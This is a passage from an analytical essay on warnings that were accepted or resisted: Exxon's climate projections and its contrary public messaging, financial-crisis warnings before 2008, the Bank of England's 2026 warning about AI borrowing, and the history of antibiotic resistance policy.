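Some of the early hesitation was reasonable. Charney's group admitted that it could not predict regional climate changes or adequately project the consequences for society. *Scientists urge nations to plan now for icecap melt*, a 1985 column in The Christian Science Monitor, objected that the Villach scientists wanted far-reaching political action based on a prediction nobody could make with certainty. Economists disagreed about how much to spend on prevention. In 1992 William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, calculated that the best policy would at first hold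 emissions only about a tenth below their uncontrolled level, though the answer depends heavily on the discount rate.

Uncertainty does not explain why emissions kept rising. By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. Fossil fuel emissions then rose by about 3% a year for most of a decade, faster than in the 1990s. Doubts about the damages lasted longer, but even by Nordhaus's cautious calculation, an immediate carbon tax was justified. Only a few governments, mostly in northern Europe, introduced one in the 1990s.

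Cost is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Fossil fuels supplied more than 80% of the world's energy in 1990, and solar power was far too expensive to replace them. Emissions growth slowed once the alternatives became cheap, as it should have if cost was the main obstacle. But governments already had cheaper options than solar. The Toronto conference expected about half of its 20% emissions cut to come from energy efficiency and conservation, and France was already getting about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants, which it had built to reduce its dependence on imported oil. The price of solar power was also partly a result of earlier choices. It fell as people built more, so governments that waited for clean energy to become cheap were relying on others to pay for the early, expensive years.

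National interest made it harder to act. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with the whole world, which makes climate change a collective action problem. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States to cut emissions without setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Their objection had some basis, since China alone accounts for more than half of the increase in fossil fuel emissions since 1990. But most of the CO2 already in the air had come from rich countries, so poorer ones could fairly ask them to go first. Some countries acted without waiting for the rest. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, although it imports more of its manufactured goods than it used to. Now that clean energy is cheap and profitable to export, national interest sometimes favours cutting emissions.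 The Global Carbon Project estimates that half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China.

The effect of organised opposition is harder to measure. By 2008 Hansen was accusing special interests of blocking the development of clean energy, and oil companies that had studied the problem themselves, including Exxon, did pay for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. These campaigns probably mattered most in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and a well-funded minority can block it. They cannot directly explain why emissions rose so fast in China and India, where governments wanted cheap power for growing economies. They may have contributed indirectly, because poorer countries had little reason to accept limits while the largest historical emitter refused them. Cost and national interest would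 probably have slowed the response anyway, but the campaigns made it easier for American politicians to do less than the warning they had endorsed required.

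## Oil companies' own climate projections

Exxon paid for campaigns against climate science while employing its own climate scientists. In July 1977, two years before Charney's group published its estimate, Exxon scientist James Black warned the top managers on the company's Management Committee that CO2 could make the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

Even when a company's scientists are convinced of a warning and its managers have read their memos, the company may not have accepted it, because nobody has endorsed it in the company's name or changed the company's plans. Exxon is the best-documented example, because journalists and courts have made so many of its internal papers public.

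### What Exxon's scientists projected

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, gathered all 32 internal company documents on human-caused warming that they knew to be public, dating from 1977 to 2002. (Exxon became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999.) They added 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 projected both future temperatures and the CO2 levels behind them. Of the 16 projections in these documents, 12 came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues, and four came from outside research.

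Supran and colleagues converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication to 2019, or to the projection's final year if that was earlier. They used the same two tests as Hausfather and colleagues, a simple comparison of temperatures and a comparison corrected for forcing.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent with observations on the simple test, and 12 (75%) were consistent after the correction. Some were high, central and low versions of the same projection, so Supran and colleagues also counted each set of versions once. Counted this way, 10 of 12 sets (83%) passed the simple test and 9 (75%) passed after the correction.

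The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C, give or take 0.03°C. The two sets also had similar skill scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Projections | Skill, simple test | Skill, corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that company scientists reported | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The 12 from the company's own models | 0.72 | 0.75 |
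| 18 academic and government projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hansen's three scenarios from 1988 | 0.38 to 0.66 | 0.28 to 0.81 |

The differences between the three averages are too small to show that anyone's models were better. Individual projections varied much more. The earliest, which Black had taken from outside research, predicted far too much warming and scored below zero after the correction. One that Exxon produced by itself in the early 1980s scored 0.82 on the simple test but narrowly failed the consistency test. The best scored 0.99. An Exxon scientist and an academic produced it, and the US Department of Energy published it in 1985.

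Company scientists also estimated when people could distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. The median estimate in 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on climate.

### What the company told the public

In 1988 an Exxon employee wrote in an internal memo that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues found that the company's scientists had not particularly emphasised uncertainty. The uncertainty in their projections was about 21%, compared with 16% for independent academics, and none of their projections suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

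Exxon's chief executives cast doubt on climate projections, even though the company's own scientists were making them. In 1999 Lee Raymond said that such projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation", although company scientists had published projections from their own climate model in 1997 and did so again in 2003. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from the climate at 450. Exxon's 1982 projection had implied a difference of 1.3°C.

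These quotations could be unrepresentative, but an earlier and broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) classified 187 company documents, including 36 paid opinion pieces in The New York Times. Of the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the newspaper pieces did, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes counted doubts about whether the world was warming only if the company expressed them after 1990, and doubts about the human role only if it expressed them after 1995.

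The internal documents go back to 1977, while the newspaper advertisements ran only from 1989 to 2004, but Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they compared documents from overlapping years. If anything, the timing makes the contrast worse for the company, because its advertisements cast doubt on human-caused warming as the evidence for it grew stronger.

### Whether Exxon accepted the warning

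Exxon circulated its 1982 projection widely among managers, but it is harder to know whether they believed it. An executive could have thought it speculative, especially since Exxon staff also wrote that year that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet.

A company's plans are better evidence of what it believes than its memos are. According to testimony that Supran gave to the Senate Budget Committee, Exxon's 1980 plan for communicating about CO2 said the research mattered to the company because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels. A 1992 paper examined how thinner sea ice would affect Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, and concluded that drilling there would become easier and cheaper. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) cites the paper as proof of how well Exxon understood warming. Regunberg campaigns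 against the industry and does not show that Exxon changed any investment because of the paper, but someone at the company took the projections seriously enough to work out what they meant for the business.

Exxon's managers clearly heard the warning, and some of them probably believed it. But the company did not endorse it publicly and argued against it for years, so it did not accept the warning in the way governments did in 1992.

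### Other companies

Supran and colleagues cite research showing that others besides Exxon were aware of possible warming: the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association, by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Total, General Motors and Ford by the 1970s. Total published an article about the danger in its company magazine in 1971. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) describes a 1983 report by Mobil's staff that doubling CO2 could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

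Shell's staff warned in a confidential 1988 report that by the time warming became detectable it might be too late for effective countermeasures. Shell went further than Exxon by telling the public much the same thing in a 1991 educational film, *Climate of Concern*. But it stayed in the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against limits on emissions, until 1998.

Supran and colleagues scored only the Exxon and ExxonMobil projections, so there is no comparable evidence of how accurate other companies' forecasts were. Awareness of a possible danger in the 1950s also fell far short of what Exxon knew by 1982.

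### The company's reply

ExxonMobil says it never suppressed its climate research, and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. This is a good answer to the accusation that it hid the science, and the most accurate projection even appeared in a government publication. But Supran and Oreskes accused the company of misleading the public about what the science showed. Publishing in specialist journals does not answer that accusation, because few newspaper readers see those journals.

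Critics can also rightly say that Exxon had no special knowledge, since the main finding of the 2023 study is that the company's projections resembled everyone else's. This weakens the popular story that Exxon was hiding a secret. But the company's defence is weaker too, because its own work had confirmed the mainstream projections that its executives later dismissed as speculation.

In a 2020 journal comment, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available newspaper pieces and had conflated Exxon and Mobil. The second objection was reasonable, because Mobil's advertisements before the merger are not evidence of whether Exxon was honest. Supran and Oreskes replied that most of the other pieces had nothing to do with climate. They then reviewed 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public,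 which largely answers both objections.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. Swarup relied on a review by an academic whom ExxonMobil had paid, and did not disclose the payment. But anyone can check the public statements and most of the internal documents, so the case against the company does not depend on trusting either side.

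The 80% figure for internal documents deserves more caution. Journalists, campaigners and the company chose which papers to release, and 32 documents are a tiny part of what a large company writes in two decades. The documents prove what some Exxon staff knew, but not what share of the staff agreed.

The critics' best point is that Exxon could project a range of temperatures without knowing what to do about them. Its best estimate in 1982 was that doubling CO2 would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming. Reasonable people could disagree about how much it was worth paying to prevent that, and ExxonMobil was entitled to argue that a treaty would cost too much. But this does not excuse Raymond's 2005 statement that science could not determine whether humans were causing the warming, because that was a claim about the evidence, not about policy.

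### Why doubt was profitable

Under the cost-loss rule, restricting fossil fuels can be worthwhile for society but not for an oil company. Suppose a restriction would prevent $1 trillion of climate damage and cost $300 billion, of which one company would pay $50 billion. Society should impose it. But if the company would suffer only 0.1% of the damage, the restriction would save it $1 billion and cost it $50 billion. The company does better to oppose the restriction even if the damage is certain to occur without it.

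In this example, a more accurate forecast does not change the company's decision, but it gives the company earlier notice of the regulations it may face. In its 1980 plan, Exxon gave this as the reason for its research. Paying for good climate science was consistent with also paying for a campaign against it.

Doubt is cheap to produce. If a regulation would cost a company $1 billion a year, a $10 million campaign pays for itself by raising the chance of a year's delay by one percentage point. Campaigners can point to real uncertainties and suggest waiting, without offering a rival forecast. Executives can do this without deliberately lying, since people easily find reasons to doubt a conclusion that would cost them a lot of money.

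### The lawsuits in late 2026

American states, cities and counties have filed dozens of lawsuits over this alleged deception, and no jury has yet decided one. New York sued Exxon in 2018, alleging that it had misled shareholders about the carbon cost it used in its internal planning, but a judge ruled for the company (Insurance Journal, 2020). That case was about accounting, so it did not settle whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science.

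Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019 under its consumer protection law. ExxonMobil (2020) called the suit the result of a plan by lawyers, activists and special interests to force a political agenda. The state's highest court refused in 2022 to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, and the two sides were still arguing over evidence in April 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The case made public the 1992 Arctic paper and the testimony of an ExxonMobil scientist, Joseph Weissman, who called the company's claims about fuel from algae "patently false" and said he had told the company so.

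On November 2, 2026, an Oregon judge allowed Multnomah County, which includes Portland, to proceed with a suit for more than $51 billion against Exxon, Chevron, Shell, BP and others. The county blames them for contributing to a 2021 heat wave that killed nearly 100 people. The companies argued that federal law bars a county from regulating global emissions. The judge replied that the county was suing over alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn, and that emissions were only a link between that alleged conduct and the harm, according to Multnomah County (2026). Chevron's lawyer said that other courts had dismissed similar claims, OPB reported in *Multnomah County's billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial* (2026).

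The US Supreme Court may soon end most of these cases. On October 5 it heard ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, argue that federal law bars a similar suit by Boulder, Colorado. The Trump administration supports the companies. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, but that Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" against the city. Boulder's suit could continue if the court decides that it is too early to rule, or if it splits 4–4, which is possible because Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part. The court had not ruled by early November. The Massachusetts case might survive even a ruling for the companies, because the state is suing over what ExxonMobil told consumers and investors, not over damage from climate change.

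### What corporate honesty would have changed

Governments would have learned little if Exxon had sent them its 1982 projections. The Charney report had already given them a similar estimate of warming, and by 1990 they also had the conclusions of the Villach scientists and the IPCC.

An admission by the company would have been more valuable than its data. People expect environmental scientists to worry about fossil fuels, but a company that warns about its own product, as some AI companies now do, is harder to dismiss if the warning could cost it money. If the whole industry had said in 1989 that its scientists agreed with Hansen, American politicians would have found it much harder to treat the science as an open question.

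In May 1997, John Browne, the chief executive of BP, said publicly that it was time to consider precautions against climate change. BP had also left the Global Climate Coalition. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote still came two months later, so one honest company evidently could not outweigh the senators' concerns about cost and fairness. This was only a partial test of what honesty across the industry would have achieved, because Exxon and others were still campaigning.

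Even a large change in American policy would have had a limited direct effect. If the United States alone had met the Toronto conference's goal, world CO2 emissions in 2005 would have been about 7% lower. The indirect effects might have been larger, because American demand could have made solar and wind power cheap sooner, and China and India would have had a weaker excuse for refusing limits. Honesty across the industry could plausibly have brought serious American action forward by several years, though it probably would not have produced the cuts scientists were asking for. An honest oil company could still have lobbied against a carbon tax, but it would have had to argue about who should pay to prevent the warming, which even governments that fully accepted the science could not agree on.

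## Financial fragility before 2008: a warning heard but only half accepted

Before 2008, several economists and officials warned financial regulators that the financial system was becoming fragile. The regulators accepted some of this, for instance that American house prices had risen too far, but they did not accept the most important part, that falling house prices could bring down large banks. Most of them did not expect a crisis, so they never got as far as arguing about who should pay to prevent one.

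The crisis began with American mortgages. Lenders made huge numbers of subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records). Banks bundled these into securities that investors around the world bought, often with borrowed money. House prices peaked in 2006 and defaults rose, but few people knew which institutions held the losses. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, credit markets froze and the world fell into its worst recession since the 1930s.

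### Five warnings

| Who and when | Audience | Warning | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooksley Born, 1998 | The derivatives industry and other US regulators | Privately traded derivatives needed more disclosure and oversight | Mortgages |
| Edward Gramlich, from about 2000 | Alan Greenspan, later the public | Subprime lenders were abusing borrowers, and many borrowers would default | Failures of large banks |
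| Claudio Borio and William White, 2003 | Central bankers | Credit and asset prices could boom and crash even when inflation was low | Where or when |
| Raghuram Rajan, 2005 | Central bankers | Pay encouraged hidden risks, and banks might run short of cash in a panic | What would set off the panic |
| Nouriel Roubini, 2006 | Economists at the IMF | A housing crash would cause a recession and cripple financial institutions | Little, though the recession came slightly later than he expected |

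Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulated some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default). In May 1998 the agency asked for comments on whether to regulate the private trade in them. Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, objected publicly the same day, as did the Treasury secretary and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That autumn Congress blocked Born's agency from writing new rules, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

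Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, privately suggested that the Fed's examiners inspect the subprime lenders that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not take it to the full board. A housing group in California had been warning Greenspan about predatory lending since 1999, according to the magazine America.

Borio and White worked at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. They wanted central banks to restrain credit booms before they burst. Most central bankers replied that nobody could reliably recognise a bubble and that it was better to cut interest rates after a crash.

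### How Rajan thought a meltdown could happen

Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies. He gave his warning in a personal capacity at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated Greenspan's career. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began with how financiers are paid. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s had mostly fixed salaries and nervous depositors, so they had little to gain from taking risks. By 2005 mutual funds, hedge funds and other investment firms managed much of the public's savings. Customers moved quickly into funds that beat their rivals but were slower to leave those that lagged, so managers gained more from a good year than they lost from a bad one.

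Such pay rewards managers for taking hidden tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Rajan gave the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. Suppose the guarantee earns 2% of the insured sum each year, and the borrower has a 2.5% yearly chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The guarantee loses money on average, but the manager has about a 78% chance of going ten years without a default and looking highly skilled.

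Managers also copy one another, because those who buy what their rivals buy cannot fall far behind. If everyone loses money together, they can blame the market and find another job. This herding pushes prices too high. Low interest rates make both habits worse, because managers who have promised fixed payments must take more risk to meet them.

In earlier crises, banks had supplied cash when markets dried up. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, frightened investors stopped lending to many companies and may have put the money into bank deposits instead, which the banks could then lend to those companies. Rajan doubted that this would work as well again. Banks had sold many of their mortgages but usually kept the portion that took the first losses, and they now relied on easy trading to hedge their more complicated products. If trading stopped, investors might distrust the banks too,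 and the banks would have no spare cash to lend.

Rajan said that all this might have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and that nobody would know until a shock tested the system. He suggested modest reforms, under which regulators might supervise hedge funds as well as banks and require top managers to keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

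### The reply at Jackson Hole

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, gave the formal response in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that new financial instruments made the system sturdier by letting institutions spread their risks. He noted that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even as share prices plunged and defaults rose, and that Japan, where banks still dominated finance, had suffered more than any other industrial economy. He also thought that employers had good reasons to restrain reckless managers, and that firms would easily evade rules on pay. He conceded that people might believe the economy was more stable than it was. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was blunter and called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

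Kohn's examples were real, but Rajan had already explained why a long calm proves little about tail risk. A system with a 2% yearly chance of meltdown has about a 67% chance of going twenty years without one. At a 1% yearly chance, that rises to about 82%, so twenty calm years barely help to tell the two apart. Rajan had also said that losses on loans might do more damage than a fall in share prices, which is mainly what the 2001 shock had been.

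### What the IMF told its members

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives the fullest account of the IMF's part in this. Nobody at the IMF followed up Rajan's analysis. Most staff thought the danger improbable, and some colleagues reportedly resented that he took the lead on a subject that belonged to another department.

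In April 2006 the IMF told its members that a slowing housing market would probably have little effect on the financial sector, because few borrowers defaulted and banks had sold many of their mortgages to investors. One of its main reports that year concluded that financial innovation had made the system "more resilient", because no single loss could cause a bank to fail if thousands of investors shared the risk of default. Most of the staff who reviewed the report doubted this conclusion, as did the IMF's management and many members of its board. One board member said that banks might still carry risk they seemed to have passed on. The IMF published the conclusion anyway. The doubters were right, because much of the risk had stayed with firms closely tied to the big banks.

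Roubini, an economist at New York University, spoke at the IMF that September. The moderator joked that the audience might need a stiff drink, and another economist objected that his forecast did not come from a mathematical model. The following April, the IMF said that risks to the world economy had declined since September.

### Who was right, and about what

Roubini came closest to predicting the whole sequence, from falling house prices to financial collapse. Rajan gave the best explanation of why the system was fragile, but did not say that mortgages would be the trigger. Born and Gramlich each identified one component of the crisis.

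Many more people predicted only that house prices would fall, which was a much weaker warning. By mid-2006 the housing bubble was on front pages and magazine covers across America. The IMF had worried about house prices since 2004, but mainly because homeowners might spend less. The fall in share prices after 2000 had also wiped out trillions of dollars of wealth, and only a mild recession followed.

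In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer listed twelve people who had seen the crisis coming. To be included, a person had to have published a forecast with some indication of timing, explained the reasoning, and linked the housing market to a wider recession. Bezemer found that the twelve had paid close attention to debt and to who owed what to whom, which most standard economic models left out. Roubini was on the list, but Rajan, Borio and White were not.

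The list shows that people could have foreseen the crisis, but it is poor evidence that these forecasters had a reliable method. Like Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras, they were chosen because they had been right. Some had poor records on other forecasts. Kurt Richebächer had been predicting disaster for years, Peter Schiff also expected the dollar to collapse, and Steve Keen lost a public bet that Australian house prices would plunge.

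Nobody has counted the similar forecasts that failed, but one came from the IMF. Its most prominent warning in these years was that investors might suddenly abandon the dollar, which would drive up interest rates and cause a global recession. Roubini had warned of this too. When the crisis came, investors rushed into the dollar and interest rates fell to new lows. An official who took warnings seriously in 2006 would have had good reason to worry about a flight from the dollar instead of the crisis that occurred.

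Officials could have justified inexpensive precautions without believing the most alarming forecasts. If a financial collapse had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the United States $5 trillion, stricter mortgage standards that prevented a fifth of the loss would be worth up to $10 billion a year. Checking that borrowers could repay their loans would also have prevented many defaults whether or not a wider crisis followed.

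### Why the warnings did not change policy

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. In 2011 its majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and that people in charge had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the SEC could have made investment banks hold more capital, but neither did.

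The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves and pressure from the financial industry. Arthur Levitt, who had opposed Born in 1998 as head of the SEC, told the commission that whenever news of a proposed rule got out, lobbyists complained to members of Congress, who then harassed the agency with letters and hearings. An annual report of the agency that insures bank deposits included a photograph of regulators and bankers cutting a stack of regulations with a chainsaw and pruning shears.

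The commission also found that senior officials did not recognise that a bursting housing bubble could threaten the whole financial system. This is a different failure from not acting on a danger they believed in. Some of their subordinates may have been more worried. In the economics blog post *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, Calculated Risk (2011) recalls regulators saying in 2005 that they were very concerned but that political appointees were blocking tighter standards. This is weak evidence because the blogger did not name the regulators and published the account after the crisis. It is plausible, though, and would mean that the warning had persuaded some staff but not the people who could act on it. The Federal Reserve's independence from elected politicians was little help while its own leaders underestimated the danger.

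Three Republican members of the commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, rejected the majority's explanation. Their *Dissenting Statement* points out that Europe had a credit bubble too, and that it went well beyond housing. This is a good reason to doubt that stricter American rules alone would have prevented the crisis, but not to doubt that they would have made it smaller.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office put most of the blame on groupthink and on deference to rich countries. Several senior staff said that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others felt unable to challenge American and British regulators, who had more data and many more economists. The IMF's regular exercise for spotting countries at risk of a crisis covered only emerging markets. In 2009 staff ran a new version on 2006 data, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks.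 That result overstates how well the method predicts crises, since its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble.

Some government officials told the evaluators that the IMF had mentioned many of the right dangers, but had put them in a long list without saying which were likely or urgent. Meyer and colleagues found the same fault in many warnings about war.

### How far the warning got

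The world's leading central bankers heard the warnings in person from Rajan and from Borio and White. Officials accepted them only in part. In 2005 Greenspan spoke of "froth" in local housing markets, and in October 2006 American regulators told banks to be more careful with unconventional mortgages. But in 2007 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, were still assuring the public that the subprime trouble would be contained. The Federal Reserve did not adopt broad rules against abusive mortgage lending until July 2008, when the lead time had run out.

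The authorities accepted the warning about house prices and risky mortgages, but responded late and weakly. They did not accept the broader warning of a financial collapse.

### What regulators changed after the crisis

Governments strengthened financial regulation only after the crisis, despite the earlier forecasts. The international Basel III rules raised the minimum common equity (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act tightened oversight of banks and brought much of the derivatives trade under regulation, as Born had wanted. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the response was fast partly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could use their powers at once.

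Some of the new rules apply automatically, without anyone having to argue for action first. Regulators score the largest international banks on measures such as size, and any bank that scores above a threshold must hold extra capital. Regulators also run regular stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession. The IMF used stress tests before 2008, but it assumed shocks that were too mild and gave little attention to whether banks could run out of cash. In Britain's 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, still well above the minimum, according to TechRound.

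Borio's work also became official policy. Under Basel III, regulators should consider raising a "countercyclical" capital buffer when the ratio of credit to GDP rises far above its long-run trend. Banks build up this buffer in booms and can use it in downturns. Researchers can test the credit indicator on every country and year, so its false alarms are on record. In the late 2010s it signalled danger in China, Canada and Hong Kong, but none of them had a systemic banking crisis within the next three years. The signal is therefore a better reason to require a little more capital than to expect a crash.

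### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that borrowing to pay for AI was growing very fast and becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

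The Bank of England's warning was closer to being acted on from the start than Rajan's was, because the Bank also regulates British banks. It had been making the same point for at least a year. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors, mostly as debt.

Yet the Bank was loosening its requirements for banks over the same period. The Financial Express (2025) reported that the 2025 warning accompanied the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the financial crisis. In July 2026 the Bank proposed lowering another requirement, the ratio of capital to total assets, by about 0.2 percentage points. Some members of its committee worried that this could increase risks in financial markets, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank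 capital requirements*. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* reported that the November warning also came with lower capital requirements, which could allow banks to lend £175 billion more. In opening remarks in December 2025, the Bank of England (2025) said its committee had considered how finance could support growth, in response to a request from the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister.

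The Bank has a reasonable defence. British banks hold far more capital than they did in 2007, and the changes should make it easier for them to keep lending in a downturn. TechRound's coverage of the 2025 decision and Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) report that the committee also kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%. Most of the borrowers are American companies that the Bank does not regulate, so higher capital requirements in Britain would do little to slow their borrowing.

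Higher requirements would, however, help British banks absorb the losses if that borrowing went wrong. Before 2008, regulators also thought that risk had moved safely from banks to markets. The Bank avoids that mistake in its November report, which says that hedge funds forced to sell in a severe crisis could pass the stress back to the banks that lend to them. But if several shocks are now more likely to arrive together, as the Bank believes, the case for cutting capital now is weaker than it would be in a calmer year.

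## Antibiotic resistance: eighty years of agreed warnings

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), that misuse could make the drug ineffective. He said that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by giving them too little penicillin to kill them, and that this had occasionally happened in patients too. He worried that people would take too little once anyone could buy it in a shop. He illustrated his moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough," with a hypothetical Mr X, who treats his own sore throat with too small a dose and infects his wife with the surviving bacteria. She dies of pneumonia that penicillin can no longer cure.

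The British government feared resistance and quickly restricted penicillin to prescriptions through the Penicillin Act of 1947. But a 1953 law let farmers buy feed containing low doses of penicillin or chlortetracycline, another antibiotic, to make animals grow faster on less food. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) quotes health officials who objected that the whole purpose of the 1947 Act had been to prevent such indiscriminate use. Other experts told them the risk was negligible.

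Since the late 1960s, hardly any government has denied that antibiotic resistance is dangerous. Resistance is therefore a better case than the 2008 financial crisis for studying what happens after officials accept a warning, because most central bankers never believed the most serious warnings they heard about the crisis.

### How antibiotics select for resistance

An antibiotic kills the bacteria that cannot resist it and leaves the rest. Fleming spoke of "educating" bacteria, although they learn nothing from the drug. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and chance mutations have made one in 100 million of them resistant. Ten are then resistant before treatment begins. The drug kills the others, so the ten no longer have to compete for food and space. If they double every hour, they will number a billion in just over a day. Usually the patient's immune system destroys such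 a small remnant first. When it fails, the infection returns, the drug no longer works, and the patient may pass the resistant bacteria to someone else.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another by exchanging small loops of DNA called plasmids. A single plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so using any one of them preserves resistance to them all. Ephraim Anderson of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service explained this to a government subcommittee in 1965, according to Kirchhelle. Three years earlier, an official report had assumed that each drug selected only for resistance to itself.

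Fleming's advice to use enough penicillin was incomplete. A full dose may cure the infection, but it also reaches the harmless bacteria in the patient's gut and favours any that are resistant, so even correct use adds some resistance. Trials have since found that shorter courses cure many common infections as well as longer ones do. Governments can slow resistance by preventing infections and avoiding unnecessary treatment, but they cannot stop it.

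### What the official reports asked for

Anderson wanted farmers to stop giving animals antibiotics to fatten them or prevent disease, at least for a time. The agriculture and health ministries spent years arguing over who should review the question. In late 1967, resistant bacteria killed fifteen babies in an outbreak that began in Middlesbrough, and the BBC linked the deaths to antibiotic overuse on farms. In 1968 the ministries set up a committee under the biologist Michael Swann, but kept Anderson off it.

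The Swann report of November 1969 recommended banning penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters and making several other drugs prescription-only. It admitted that it could not measure the danger, but said a "cry for more research" should not delay action. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, the agriculture minister accepted the report's main recommendations on the day of publication, though he saw "no cause for immediate alarm". The ban took effect in 1971.

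It left a large loophole because vets could still prescribe the same drugs, at higher doses, for animals that were not ill, and they earned a 50% markup. Swann's committee criticised this practice but proposed no enforceable limit. Kirchhelle reports that British animals received about 168 tons of antibiotics in 1967 and 337 tons in 2016. These totals ignore changes in the number of animals, and the later one includes pets, so they are only a rough guide. But FarmingUK's *Select committee fails to tackle antibiotic use in livestock* reports that a committee of MPs also concluded that banning growth promoters while allowing routine preventive use had failed to reduce the total amount used.

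In April 1998 a House of Lords committee warned of a return to the time before antibiotics. It said that between 5 and 50% of family doctors' antibiotic prescriptions were unjustified and asked for better medical training, according to Times Higher Education's *Antibiotics short on experts* (1998). Farming and veterinary leaders denied overusing the drugs, FWi's *Vets and farmers deny over-use of antibiotics* (1998) reported. The government agreed with the committee. Its formal reply that December, *Resistance to Antibiotics and other Antimicrobial Agents*, called resistance "a major public health threat" and promised better surveillance, new prescribing guidelines and an expert advisory group. The government also set aside £0.5 million for publicity, about one penny per person. British doctors were prescribing fewer antibiotics by 2000 than in 1995, but the decline began before the Lords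 reported. In 2001 the Lords committee called progress "too slow", according to CORDIS's *UK Lords call for action to prevent the rise of superbugs*.

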